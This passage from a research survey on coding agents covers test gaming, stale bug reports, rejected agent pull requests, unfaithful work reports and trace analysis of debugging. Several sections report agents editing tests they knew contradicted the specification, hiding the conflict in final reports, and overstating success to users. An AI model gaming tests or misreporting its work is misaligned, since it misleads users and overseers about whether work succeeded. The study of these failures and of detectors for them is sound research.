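A separate agent wrote the tests, and the repair agent couldn't change them. Weak tests still lowered the repair agent's success rate below what it achieved with no tests. Good tests raised the rate by roughly three to five percentage points. When both agents were trained, the success rate was 72.6%, which is 11.4 points higher than the untrained repair agent's rate without tests. Training the repair agent accounted for 7.1 of those points.

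This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that frozen tests can hold an agent back. The comparison in the table varies the quality of the tests, so it can't show how much of the benefit comes from writing them separately or from freezing them. Tao and colleagues also acknowledge that, even with separate authorship, two agents reading the same issue can misread it in the same way.

The rule that a test must fail on the original code also assumes that the bug exists. If someone has already fixed the bug, a correct test for the reported behaviour will pass and the harness will reject the test. The test agent has up to five attempts to produce a failing test, and on working code it could succeed by writing a wrong expectation. The repair agent would then have to make an unneeded fix to pass that test. Tao and colleagues' experiments used only bugs that were still present, so this risk remains untested.

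Agents struggle to write good tests even when the code works. In *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), an agent's tests had to pass on working code, fail when that code was replaced with a stub that does nothing, and cover the cases on an expert's checklist. The best agent, GPT-5.4 in Codex, succeeded on 44.4% of the tasks.

### Honest mistakes and gaming

An agent may edit a test incorrectly because it misunderstands a requirement, or it may game the score by making an edit it knows is wrong so that the test passes. Both can produce the same edited test, so the final files may not show which happened, though other evidence can help. For this reason, *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which measured cheating across 44 model versions, says that its measure identifies rule-breaking and not intent.

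| Evidence | Points to a mistake | Points to gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the edit | The agent believes that the new expectation is correct | The agent notes that the test contradicts the specification, then satisfies it anyway |
| Behaviour on related inputs | The same misunderstanding appears in all of them | The program follows the specification except in the tested case |
| Behaviour when the edit can't improve the score | The agent makes the same edit | The agent leaves the test alone or reports the conflict |
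| Final report | The agent describes the change and defends it | The agent leaves out the conflict |

An agent's stated beliefs are the most direct evidence of whether it misunderstood the task. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 episodes in which agents running five models cheated on a test that contradicted the specification. In 454 of them (97%), two judges agreed that the agent's reasoning had recognised the conflict, so few of these agents can have misunderstood the task. In 161 episodes, the agent called its own solution a hack or cheating.

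Conflicts between the tests and the issue may be harder to notice in a large project. Biyani and Dvijotham asked GPT-5.6 Sol whether the tests in altered SWE-bench tasks contradicted the issue. Even by majority vote over five attempts, it missed 39.8% of the conflicts. An agent working on a repair could overlook one in good faith.

An agent's stated reasons can also be ambiguous. One ImpossibleBench task was to make Django, a web framework, stop using an outdated option name, but the altered test still required the old name. Claude Opus 4.1 kept the old name and justified this as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had misunderstood the task or made up an excuse, and a judge model accepted the explanation. Across the SWE-bench tasks, judge models caught only 42% to 65% of the cheating.

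When an agent's reasoning is unclear or hidden, the rest of its program can help show whether the agent understood the task. *Criminal Career Patterns* also records whether each solution passes the four tests that agree with the specification. A program that passes those four and departs from the specification only where the fifth test requires it probably comes from an agent that understood the task.

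*Truthgate* (2026) gave a Claude Sonnet 5.5 agent impossible tasks with one of four single-sentence notices meant to deter cheating, and each notice cut cheating by 64% to 95%. A warning shouldn't correct a misunderstanding, so much of that cheating was probably deliberate. The drop in GPT-5's rate when it could flag a task is harder to interpret. Without that option, the agent may have been gaming the score, or it may have thought it had to submit something that passed. A more direct experiment would be to tell the agent that separate hidden tests decide the score and check whether it still edits the visible ones.

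An agent's disclosure of a conflict is useful evidence of what it knew, but the lack of one is only weak evidence. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, agents disclosed the conflict at least partly in 259 of the 467 final reports and misrepresented the code in 101. A keyword search found only 95 of the 259 disclosures, so the count depends on the method. In *Truthgate*, agents disclosed every cheat when asked and almost none otherwise. Agents that make honest mistakes also disclose nothing, because they have no conflict to report.

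### When the test really is wrong

Sometimes an agent should change a test because the test is wrong. Biyani and Dvijotham searched recent GitHub issues and pull requests for reports of incorrect tests and confirmed 22 cases by hand. In such cases, the agent should explain the change and base the new expected result on documentation or an agreed specification, not on the program's current output.

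SpecGuard looks for this kind of independent support before an agent starts work. One agent writes a formal model of the intended behaviour from the issue and the code, without seeing the tests. Another translates the tests into the same formal language, and a third connects the two. A proof checker then determines whether the formal model fails any of the tests. Using GPT-5.6 Sol as the language model, SpecGuard reported a conflict in nine of the 22 genuine cases, reported no conflict in one and reached no conclusion in 12. It also wrongly reported conflicts in 6.0% of unaltered SWE-bench tasks.

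SpecGuard's proof is only as reliable as its formal model, which depends on the issue describing the intended behaviour correctly. Given the mistaken complaint about UTC times, SpecGuard could prove that a correct test contradicts the issue. An agent that took this as proof that the test was faulty would change both the test and the working function.

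## Evidence from agents in use and from bug trackers

FixedBench shows what agents do with a report of a bug that somebody has already fixed. The number of unneeded fixes they make in real projects also depends on how often they get such reports. Bug trackers, the databases where projects collect issues, offer some evidence on this, but the main studies of them predate coding agents.

### How many reports describe no bug

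The highest rate of duplicate bug reports that Gloaguen and colleagues cite is 49%, for the email program Thunderbird, in data that end in 2008. The average across nine projects was 28%, and the lowest rate was 8%, for the web server Tomcat. Most of the duplicates came from people who had filed ten reports or fewer.

A duplicate report can describe a bug that still exists. Suppose three users report the same crash on Monday and the developers fix it on Friday. The second and third reports are duplicates, but until Friday the crash is real, and an agent that receives any of the three should fix it. After Friday, any report still open is stale, including the first. To estimate the rate of stale reports from the duplicate rate, we would need to know how many duplicates arrive or stay open after the fix, and the figures for the nine projects don't include that. They also count duplicates that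 somebody had already labelled, and an agent working only on open reports would not see those.

Herzig and colleagues found that 33.8% of bug reports were misclassified. They studied only reports that developers had closed as fixed, which left out those rejected as invalid or never reproduced, so the figure doesn't measure how often reported bugs don't exist. Of the reports filed as bugs, 9.0% were requests for improvements, 3.9% asked for new features and 2.8% led to a reorganisation of the code. Developers resolved another 5.1% by correcting the documentation, and these are the clearest cases of working code. In one of them, a Tomcat user complained that the program ignored a setting called `compressableMimeTypes`, and the developers corrected the spelling in the documentation. An agent given the same report might have changed the program to accept the misspelling.

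Reports that developers cannot reproduce are closer to what we want to count. *Works For Me! Characterizing Non-reproducible Bug Reports* (Erfani Joorabchi, Mirzaaghaei and Mesbah, 2014) covers 188,319 reports from six projects, excluding duplicates and invalid reports. Developers had closed 17% of them as non-reproducible at least once, with rates ranging from 4% at a company that makes mobile apps to 28% for Firefox. The study also examines 1,643 of the non-reproducible reports to find out why nobody could reproduce them. The last column of the table is an interpretation and not part of the study.

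| Reason | Share of the sample | What an agent should usually do |
|---|---|---|
| Another change had already fixed the bug | 45% | Change nothing |
| The reporter's software, settings or hardware differed | 24% | Look for a fault in the environment first |
| The report had too little information | 14% | Ask for more |
| The reporter expected different behaviour | 12% | Leave the program alone, and perhaps clarify the documentation |
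| The failure came and went at random | 3% | Keep investigating |
| Other, such as a mistake by the reporter | 2% | Depends on the case |

About 8% of all the reports (17% × 45%) probably described a bug that was already gone, and a similar calculation gives about 2% for misread behaviour. These estimates are rough because the mobile app company supplied 39% of the sample but only 2% of the non-reproducible reports.

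A project's history doesn't always show which change fixed a bug. One Firefox developer closed a report, explaining that "we don't know which checkin (recorded code change) fixed this". An agent that searched the Git history for that fix might have found nothing and concluded that the bug was still there.

Developers can also fail to reproduce a real bug. They later marked 3% of the non-reproducible reports as fixed, and about two-thirds of a sample of those had needed a code change. So roughly 2% of the non-reproducible reports described a real bug that developers later fixed. The share that described real bugs may be higher, since developers may never have looked at some of the reports again.

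### From base rates to unneeded fixes

None of these studies measures what share of the bug reports people give to coding agents are stale. If 10% were stale, and an agent edited the program in 35% of those cases, as the best model did in FixedBench, then 3.5% of all runs would end in an unneeded fix.

A reviewer sees patches, not runs. Let *s* be the share of stale reports, *e* the share of stale reports on which the agent edits the program, and *r* the share of real bugs on which it does so. The share of patches that are unneeded is then

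*s* × *e* / [*s* × *e* + (1 − *s*) × *r*]

If the agent edits the program for every real bug, 35 of its 935 patches (3.7%) are unneeded. This rises to 175 of 675 (26%) if half of the reports are stale.

How often an agent receives reports of bugs that no longer exist therefore depends heavily on where the reports come from. A developer who asks an agent to fix a crash they have just seen will rarely supply such a report, but an agent working through a project's old open issues probably receives many more. Erfani Joorabchi and colleagues found that non-reproducible reports stayed active about three months longer than others, so reports of bugs that no longer exist can accumulate in a backlog.

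The calculation covers only bugs that somebody has already fixed. Misread behaviour, environment faults and imagined defects would add to the total, and their edit rates may be quite different.

### Reports that AI tools write

Since those studies, AI tools have increased the number of bug reports that some projects receive. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimates that a popular project used to receive two or three bug reports a week. Some now receive hundreds at once, and many of the people who send them can't answer the maintainers' follow-up questions.

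Bug reports for QEMU, an open-source program that imitates computer hardware, began to climb steeply around March 2026. Bennée (2026) recounts in *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age* that one person filed 120 plausible-looking issues within a few minutes. Worthless reports have become harder to recognise, and the maintainers have had to debate how much effort to spend on them, because they might miss genuine bugs among so many reports.

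One QEMU report runs to nearly 4,000 words and includes a test program. After reading it for a while, Bennée worked out that it was about tampering with the data QEMU sends while moving a running virtual machine, which can make the receiving side shut itself down. The behaviour may well be real, but Bennée could not tell whether it is a serious problem and expects a specialist will have to decide. An agent assigned the same report would also have to judge how serious the problem is, and it couldn't determine that from a working test program.

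Many of these reports also contain long root-cause analyses of varying quality. Bennée asks people to cut speculation about the cause before they submit. This is good advice if an agent will do the repair, since agents in the experiments with planted explanations often adopted a wrong diagnosis from the issue text. Bennée doesn't say how many of QEMU's reports are false.

*High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a talk by curl's lead developer, shows an early AI-written report that invented the faulty function, the crash and the debugging session. The project stopped paying for vulnerability reports in February 2026. By October, Stenberg described most reports as accurate enough to be useful, with a low rate of invented ones. The maintainers now struggle with duplicates from people running the same tools, and with many reports that present an ordinary bug as a security hole.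 Each report takes hours to days to assess, and better reports take longer.

The two accounts differ on how easy it is to get rid of invented reports, but both projects now spend much of their time judging plausible ones. According to CyberScoop, AI tools raise more false alarms on code in languages such as C, which allow memory errors that safer languages prevent. QEMU and curl are both written mainly in C, which may affect the reports they receive.

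GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, ran a pilot in which they checked AI findings before maintainers saw them. Thousands of raw findings became 99 private reports to six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). According to the Taiwanese news article *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (商傳媒, 2026), a Microsoft model scanned the code, GitHub's security team removed duplicates, and seven researchers confirmed each remaining problem by hand and worked out a solution. They spent about two days on each project. By 15 November 2026, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 problems, and 14 of the fixes had reached an official release.

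"Thousands" means at least 2,000, so fewer than one raw finding in 20 became a report. The rest weren't all false alarms, because the team also dropped duplicates, and neither account gives a separate count of the findings that proved wrong. The panel in PROBE rejected a far smaller share of findings than the pilot dropped. The 44 unfixed problems aren't evidence of false reports, since the team had confirmed them and the maintainers may not have had time to fix them.

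The pilot shows how much reading time the checks can save. A maintainer of ImageMagick, one of the six projects, told the organisers that reading and understanding a security report normally takes 30 minutes to an hour. At that pace, 2,000 unfiltered findings would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours.

### Why maintainers reject agents' fixes

If agents often submitted unneeded fixes, we might expect maintainers to reject them and say why. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) examined 3,225 fixes that Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude proposed to GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. Maintainers or automatic rules closed 1,497 (46.4%) without merging them. The fixes date from 2025 at the latest, so newer models have replaced the ones that wrote them.

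Two researchers independently read the discussions of 306 randomly chosen rejected fixes, and a third settled the 93 cases where they disagreed. They identified 14 reasons for rejection, none of which is that the bug did not exist. The table shows the reasons closest to this report's questions.

| Question | Closest recorded reason | Rejected fixes, of 306 |
|---|---|---|
| Was the fix unnecessary? | None | – |
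| Had somebody already fixed the bug? | Another pull request or a better alternative replaced it | 18 (5.9%) |
| Was the diagnosis wrong? | The fix was incorrect or incomplete | 17 (5.6%) |
| | The developers solved the problem in a different way | 8 (2.6%) |
| | The agent misunderstood the requirements | 2 (0.7%) |

Even these matches are loose. A replaced pull request usually means two people or agents were working on the same real bug, although in some cases the other fix may have gone in before the agent started. The three reasons in the lower rows account for 27 fixes (8.8%), but an agent that diagnoses a bug correctly can also write an incorrect patch or choose an approach the maintainers don't like.

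The most common reason identified was inactivity: a timer closed 53 of the 306 pull requests (17.3%) because nobody had responded for a set period. Another 23 failed because the agent broke down or became unreachable, and 21 because the automatic build or tests failed. The researchers found no clear reason for 151 (49.3%).

In two-thirds of the sample, either a timer closed the request or nobody left a clear explanation. Unneeded fixes could be rare or common in this group. The overall rejection rate of 46.4% is also a poor measure of bad diagnoses, because it includes both faulty patches and good ones that nobody read.

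Maintainers still spend time on these requests. Among the fixes they rejected because of how the agent had implemented them, the median patch changed 103 lines. A field in the closing form with options such as "could not reproduce" and "already fixed" would take them little effort and would give researchers the missing category.

### What agents claim about their fixes

Conversations between developers and agents contain details that pull requests leave out. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) used SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations, to compare what agents reported about their work with the recorded commands and outputs.

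In one conversation, a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that sets up the tables and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program need them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When the user objected, the agent reread its routine and found that it skipped any block of text that began with a comment. Every block began with one, so the routine discarded every database command.

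The bug in this case was real, and the agent may have been right that the program needed to create the tables earlier. The agent's mistake was to report a result it had not observed. Starting the server once would have shown whether the fix worked, but the agent left that to the user.

Yang and colleagues took one work report from each of several hundred randomly chosen conversations. Of the 435 usable reports, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or did not support. These claims include small errors, such as a wrong number of files, so 37.2% isn't the share of fixes that failed.

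To find out what kinds of claims agents get wrong, they examined a separate set of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. A claim could be of more than one kind.

| Problem | Claims, of 339 |
|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) |
| Misreported actions, numbers or test results | 45 (13.3%) |
| Faulty technical explanation | 42 (12.4%) |
| Real work or evidence credited to the wrong thing | 28 (8.3%) |

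In the third group, 25 claims (7.4% of the total) stated a cause as fact when the evidence did not establish it. These are the closest to wrong diagnoses. In one case, an audio program played nothing. An assistant agent suggested that one component might not be receiving any sound, and the main agent then reported as fact that the component carries no audio. The main agent replaced the code, and the new version compiled, but compiling is not evidence of what caused the silence. A later attempt succeeded by bypassing a whole chain of components, so it could not show which part of the chain was at fault.

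The 7.4% probably understates how often agents assert an unproven cause, because the set includes only claims that a user challenged. Users can easily see that a program still crashes, but they have little reason to question an explanation if the program now works. The set therefore under-represents successful fixes that came with a false explanation of the cause.

Some of the overstated successes came from agents that did run a test. After rebuilding a plugin, one agent started it in isolation, with a stand-in for the program it connects to. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it would start without hanging. It hung when used with the real program. The test could have passed whether or not the problem was still there.

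Correcting a challenged claim took a median of three further messages from the user and about six minutes of recorded agent time. A separate model can catch many of these claims earlier. Yang and colleagues built a checker on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim with the trace, using their list of common problems. It found 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of its alarms were correct. The same model found 59.7% when they simply asked it to look for unfaithful claims. The checker tests only whether the trace supports a claim, so a claim can still pass if the agent misread the task and tested the wrong behaviour.

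### Unneeded fixes that nobody notices

The user discovered that the database fix had failed because the errors were still there after a restart. A restart can't reveal that a fix was unneeded if the bug was already gone, because the user sees no error and reasonably concludes that the agent's patch worked. Maintainers may then merge the change under a title that calls it a fix, and anyone who later counts merged pull requests will record it as a success.

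Field studies are therefore likely to miss unneeded fixes that do little visible damage. Fixes that address the wrong cause are a little easier to find, because the original symptom can return under different conditions, but someone then has to connect the new failure to the old patch.

Reading pull requests more closely has not yet solved the problem. In *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu (2026) tried to measure whether 1,454 pull requests from agents contained suitable evidence that the change worked, and compared each with a human pull request from the same project. They expected agents to supply such evidence less often, but agents appeared to do better on all four measures. The gap shrank considerably once they controlled for the size of the change, links to issues and the presence of test files. Their method, which relied partly on a judge model, agreed with two human labelers only 4% to 60%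 of the time, and the labelers barely agreed with each other.

Agents often write tidy descriptions and link to the issue, and a judge model may give them credit for this. It may also give developers too little credit, since a developer may have tested a change thoroughly without mentioning it in the pull request. Dautovi and Wu add that whether a project merges a change depends partly on its policies, on how much attention reviewers have and on their relationship with the contributor.

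A more direct check would be to take a random sample of merged agent fixes, restore the code as it was just before each fix, and try to reproduce the reported failure. If the failure doesn't occur, the fix may have been unnecessary. Researchers would then have to rule out the other explanations that Erfani Joorabchi and colleagues found, such as a different environment or a report with too little detail, and some cases would remain undecided.

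## Studies that read hypothesis testing from agent traces

A merged pull request rarely shows whether the agent tested its diagnosis. The agent's trace might, but researchers have to label its parts before they can count anything. A script can assign most coarse labels. Finer labels come closer to measuring hypothesis testing, but they depend on how a person or a model interprets the agent's text.

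### One run with three sets of labels

The coarsest method assigns each step in a trace to a phase of the work, such as locating the fault, reproducing the failure, fixing the fault or verifying the fix. A finer method records the type of action, and the finest records what the step contributes to the agent's reasoning. The table applies all three to an invented run about an online shop that still shows the old price after an update.

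| Step | Phase | Action | Role in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the product page and sees the old price | Reproduce | Command | Test, then evidence |
| Searches the code for the place where the page gets its price | Locate | Search | Test, then evidence |
| Writes that the cache is probably out of date | Locate | Reasoning | Hypothesis |
| Queries the database and finds the old price there too | Locate | Command | Test, then evidence against the hypothesis |
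| Shortens the time that the cache keeps a price | Fix | File edit | Commitment to the hypothesis |
| Runs the cache's tests, which pass | Verify | Command | Test, then evidence |

The database held the old price, so the cache was probably not at fault, but the agent changed it anyway. Only the last column shows this mistake. The run's phases look ideal, and its action types also look healthy, with a short search, one edit and a passing test at the end.

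### Phases and action patterns

*What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) introduces TraceProbe, a program that sorts every step of an agent's run into one of nine action types, such as searching, reading a file, editing a file or running a command. It then looks for exactly defined patterns, such as a search loop, which is at least ten searches or file reads in a row with no edit or test command between them. The paper applies TraceProbe to 2,500 runs, in which five combinations of harness and model each attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.

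| Pattern | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Search loop | 41.1% | 56.1% |
| Reading the same file three times within ten actions without editing it | 34.0% | 44.7% |
| No test command in the last steps after the final edit | 63.2% | 58.2% |
| Claiming success with no passing test after the final edit | 7.6% | 9.5% |

Search loops were the clearest sign of failure. The published counts imply that 34% of runs with a search loop failed, compared with 22% of runs without one. But loops are more common on hard tasks, which agents fail more often anyway. Loops appeared in 34.2% of runs on tasks that a person could fix within 15 minutes and 67.6% of runs on tasks that would take more than an hour.

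If a run's chance of a search loop depended only on which of three difficulty groups its task belonged to, loops would appear in 43.5% of successful runs and 49.8% of failed ones. By this estimate, difficulty group accounts for about 6 percentage points of the observed 15-point gap. The rest may come from poor searching, differences in difficulty within each group, or differences between the agents.

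Shu and colleagues then applied the same rules to 266 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. Search loops were again more common in failed runs. Ending without a test was also more common in failed runs, although it had been slightly more common in successful runs on the first benchmark.

The labels for verification are also unreliable. TraceProbe found a test command near the end of about 38% of runs, but it recorded a test command that passed, at any point, in only 1.4% to 4.4% of runs, depending on the agent. The rules may have missed many passes, or the tests may not have run properly. In either case, these labels can't establish how well the agents verified their fixes.

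Comparing two runs on the same task is more informative. Shu and colleagues paired failed runs with successful ones and found that the two typically began working on different functions about 20 steps before the failed run ended. Some failed runs never found the right file, others found the file but missed the function, and others edited the right function incorrectly. The last group could include both runs that misdiagnosed the bug and runs that diagnosed it correctly but produced a faulty fix, and action labels don't distinguish between them.

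### A graph of reasoning steps

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) labelled the agents' reasoning itself in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. The agents worked on tasks in eight scientific domains, such as running molecular simulations and identifying unknown compounds. None of the tasks was software debugging, although working out a hidden network of resistors from measurements is fairly similar. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all from 2024 or 2025.

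The whole study, published in April 2026, includes more than 25,000 runs, but the researchers describe a set of 626 traces for the reasoning analysis. They used only agents that write out their reasoning between actions. The analysis had three steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the trace in overlapping stretches of 20 messages and labelled hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments and commitments. A judgment interprets a result, and a commitment is an answer that the agent has settled on without full support.
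2. The same model drew links between the labelled steps, for example from a hypothesis to its test, or from a result to the judgment it informed. An update is a link from one hypothesis to a revised version.
3. A program searched the resulting graph for patterns.

The main patterns were as follows.

| Pattern | What the graph contains | Share of traces |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored evidence | A result with no link to later reasoning | 68% |
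| Untested claim | A hypothesis with no link to a test | 53% |
| Fixed belief | No revised hypothesis anywhere in the trace | 71% |
| Revision after refutation | Evidence that leads to a changed hypothesis | 26% |
| Convergent evidence | Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

A trace counts towards these shares if the pattern occurs in it at least once, so agents may have ignored far less than 68% of their evidence. If an agent left one result in 18 unlinked, at random, a trace with 20 results would have a 68% chance of containing at least one unlinked result.

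A fixed belief isn't necessarily a fault, since an agent whose first idea is right has nothing to revise. A "test" here is any action that seeks information, including looking something up, so a hypothesis can count as tested even if none of the agent's actions could distinguish it from other explanations. If only tests that could do so counted, the share of traces with an untested claim would probably be above 53%.

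Ignored evidence was most common in domains where the agent only had to carry out a known procedure, at 82%, compared with 60% in domains where it had to form and test hypotheses. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that agents don't adapt their reasoning to the problem. Another possible explanation is that an agent following a known procedure has less reason to comment on each result.

Three experts checked the model's labels on 25 traces. They agreed with the model on 95.7% of items and with each other on 92.6%. Cohen's kappa between the experts was only 0.07, because they marked nearly everything as correct and would often have agreed by chance. The researchers prefer an adjusted measure, which came to 0.85, but with two categories this is twice the agreement rate minus one, so it adds no information.

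The experts appear to have judged only the labels and links that the model added, so the agreement figures don't show how often it missed a link. This matters because evidence counts as ignored when it has no link.

### When a result goes unmentioned

The method probably missed some links. The labelling model had instructions to leave out any link it was unsure of and not to infer unstated thoughts. It also read only 20 messages at a time, so it may have missed cases in which an agent used a result much later.

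The rules also don't allow a direct link from a result to the next test. If an agent lists the files in a directory and then opens one without comment, it has plainly used the list, but the list may appear in the graph as ignored evidence. People also leave steps unstated, as when Vessey's programmers repaired the flag without first naming it as a hypothesis.

The main published example of ignored evidence is ambiguous, because the agent had evidently read the evidence but used it badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify a molecule, and a tool gave it 20 candidates, including the right one. The agent wrote that it would focus on the candidates with a certain chemical group, then tried structures of its own instead of working through the list.

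In a much stronger example, an agent proposed an isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum, which had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had one from three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", which shows that it had noticed the conflict, but it then blamed errors in the simulation and submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer. An unresolved contradiction appeared in 23% of Claude's traces, 24% of GPT-4o's and 8% of GPT-OSS-120B's.

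A trace that doesn't mention a result is weak evidence that the agent ignored it, so "unmentioned" would be a safer label. To find out whether a result affected what the agent did, researchers could change the result, restart the agent from that point and see whether its next actions change.

### Making agents record and check their hypotheses

Even with perfect labels, researchers could learn only which habits accompany success. To test whether a habit causes success, they have to impose it on some runs and not on others. In an early attempt to impose a habit, Kang and colleagues gave ChatGPT a scientific debugging prompt in 2023.

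*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) imposes stricter rules on agents that study materials. The agent must register each hypothesis with the probability that it is true. It can change that probability only by attaching evidence, and if the evidence is a calculation, it must certify that the result is trustworthy. The software accepts the verdict "supported" only at a probability of 0.8 or more and "refuted" only at 0.2 or less. In one run, a hypothesis about electronic structure fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The agent then revised the hypothesis, and the new version fell from 0.58 to 0.18.

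The study compared three runs of GPT-5.5 under this protocol with three runs of an agent that made plans instead. The planning agent spent 83% of its labelled steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. Under the protocol, the agent updated its beliefs immediately after a piece of evidence 78% of the time. But the protocol gives the agent a tool for updating beliefs, and the analysis counts each use of that tool. The planning agent's updates counted only if it described them in its text without being asked. The comparison also measured the agents' behaviour, not the quality of their answers, so it can't show that the protocol improved their reasoning.

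The agent also chooses its own probabilities and judges its own evidence. No hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 was refuted. Takahara and Mizoguchi point out that the agent may have been right to be confident, or may not have tested those hypotheses severely enough. The second explanation would be a form of confirmation bias.

A missing entry is more informative when the rules require a log, because it clearly shows that the agent didn't follow them. In one run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations, but never attached a result to any of the hypotheses.

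*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a planning aid by switching it on and off while keeping the model and the rest of the harness the same. The aid asks the agent to write a plan and shows it the current version on every turn. It helped weaker models keep going long enough to attempt an edit, so they succeeded more often. Stronger models mainly did less redundant checking after their edits, which cut costs but barely changed accuracy. Fewer verification steps in a trace therefore don't necessarily mean a worse result.

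The type of check seems to matter more than the number of checks. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared several procedures on SWE-bench Verified using the same model and harness.

| Procedure | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 37.8% |
| Repeated review by the agent of its own work | 36.8% |
| Eight separate attempts | 46.8% |
| Search guided by tests run with and without the patch | 52.8% |

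Between 78% and 85% of the agent's reviews of its own work led to no change in the code. The last procedure gave the agent's test no credit if it passed both with and without the patch. The test therefore had to discriminate between the hypothesis that the patch fixes the bug and the hypothesis that it does nothing. The procedure used about half as many steps as eight separate attempts. It also made the agent try different locations and types of repair, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the stricter test.

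The same check could expose some unneeded fixes. If somebody had already fixed the bug, a correct test would pass with and without the agent's patch. But all the tasks contained real bugs, so the experiment did not test this use.

### Training that rewards debugging behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning on repair tasks, a model makes several attempts and receives a reward of 1 for a patch that passes the tests and 0 for one that fails. If every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from the differences between them. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore had the model compare its failed attempts in pairs. The model favoured attempts that searched in the right place, gathered useful evidence or made a plausible edit. These attempts received a small bonus, but a failed attempt never scored above a successful one.

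On SWE-bench Verified, this raised the success rate of Qwen3-14B from 31.0% to 33.2%. With random bonuses of the same size, the rate was 30.9%, so the ranking mattered. For Qwen3-32B, the rate rose from 34.4% to 35.5%. These figures are averages over three evaluation runs and don't account for variation between training runs.

The gain may not come from better debugging habits. The model could see the correct patch while comparing attempts, so it may have rewarded attempts for resembling that patch. The random bonuses don't rule this out. The measured habits also barely changed. With the bonus, the agent looked at a relevant file before its first edit 74.8% of the time, up from 73.3%, and its rate of testing after an edit rose from 30.1% to 31.1%.

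Mohsin and colleagues rewarded a more specific skill, writing tests that catch wrong patches. They trained on 230 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and evaluated on the other 270. In the first stage, the model imitated selected runs, and its first-attempt success rate rose from 31.9% to 35.2%. In the second stage, the harness made faulty variants of the model's patch. The model received a reward for tests that detected these variants and a larger reward for a correct patch. This stage raised the success rate to 43.0%, and on SWE-Bench Pro from 15.7% to 20.2%.

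On a fixed set of patches, the trained model's tests rejected 87.4% of the wrong ones, up from 73.0% after the first stage, and accepted more of the correct ones. Training only on whether patches were correct produced about a third of this improvement, so the reward for catching faulty variants probably produced most of the rest. That comparison concerns test quality, and the rise in success on repair tasks may come more from the reward for correct patches.

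The reward also included a small bonus for reproducing the failure before editing. The original model already did this in 94.4% of its runs on SWE-bench Verified, yet it resolved fewer than a third of the tasks. During the first stage of training, the reproduction rate fell to 92.1% while the success rate rose. Reproducing a failure may still be useful, but a step this common can't explain why some runs succeed and others fail.

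### Giving agents a diagnosis

Agents would benefit from better hypothesis testing only if a better diagnosis led to better repairs. Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* by working out a diagnosis automatically and adding it to the issue.

Their program runs passing and failing tests and records details such as which conditions held and how values compared. It then lists the points where the failing runs differ from the passing ones, in order of execution. They call this list a cause chain. In their example, a function should return the middle of three numbers. A simple ranking of suspicious lines points to line 6, but a passing test runs that line too. The function goes wrong there only if *y* is smaller than *x*, and a cause chain can include that condition.

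Smytzek and colleagues gave these chains to five repair agents on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the agents resolved 70.9% of tasks on average, up from 48.5% without the chains. With Qwen3.5, they resolved 56.1%, up from 31.2%. In control runs, a chain from a different issue made almost no difference, and putting the causes in random order or giving only their locations removed most of the gain. The agents therefore benefited from an explanation of the particular failure, not just from a longer prompt or a hint about where to look.

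These gains are about ten times as large as the gain from rewarding debugging behaviour in Qwen3-14B, but a cause chain gives the agent much of the diagnosis, whereas the reward is meant to train the model to find it. The chains also come from the benchmark's own tests, which an agent doesn't normally see, so in ordinary use somebody would first have to write a test that reproduces the failure. Access to the tests doesn't fully explain the gains, because RepairAgent, one of the five agents, already ran them and still gained the most.

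Smytzek and colleagues confirm that each condition listed in a cause chain separates failing runs from passing ones, but they don't change the condition to see whether the failure disappears. By Zeller's standard, the agent still has to run that experiment to prove the cause.

### Differences within and between models

Many trace features identify an agent better than they predict its success. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) used rules to label the actions in 143,209 runs. They found 60 pairs of agents that used the same harness and had success rates within one percentage point. Every pair differed on at least two of six measures, such as the number of actions, the share spent exploring and the number of tests. When they split one agent's runs into random halves, the halves differed on at least two measures only 6.4% of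 the time.

A simple matching method using a profile of eight such features picked the right agent out of 111 in 85.1% of attempts on code from other projects, compared with 0.9% by chance. Differences in the tasks each agent had attempted may have helped. The labels are imperfect, since the rules agreed with a panel of six language models on 82.4% of basic action types.

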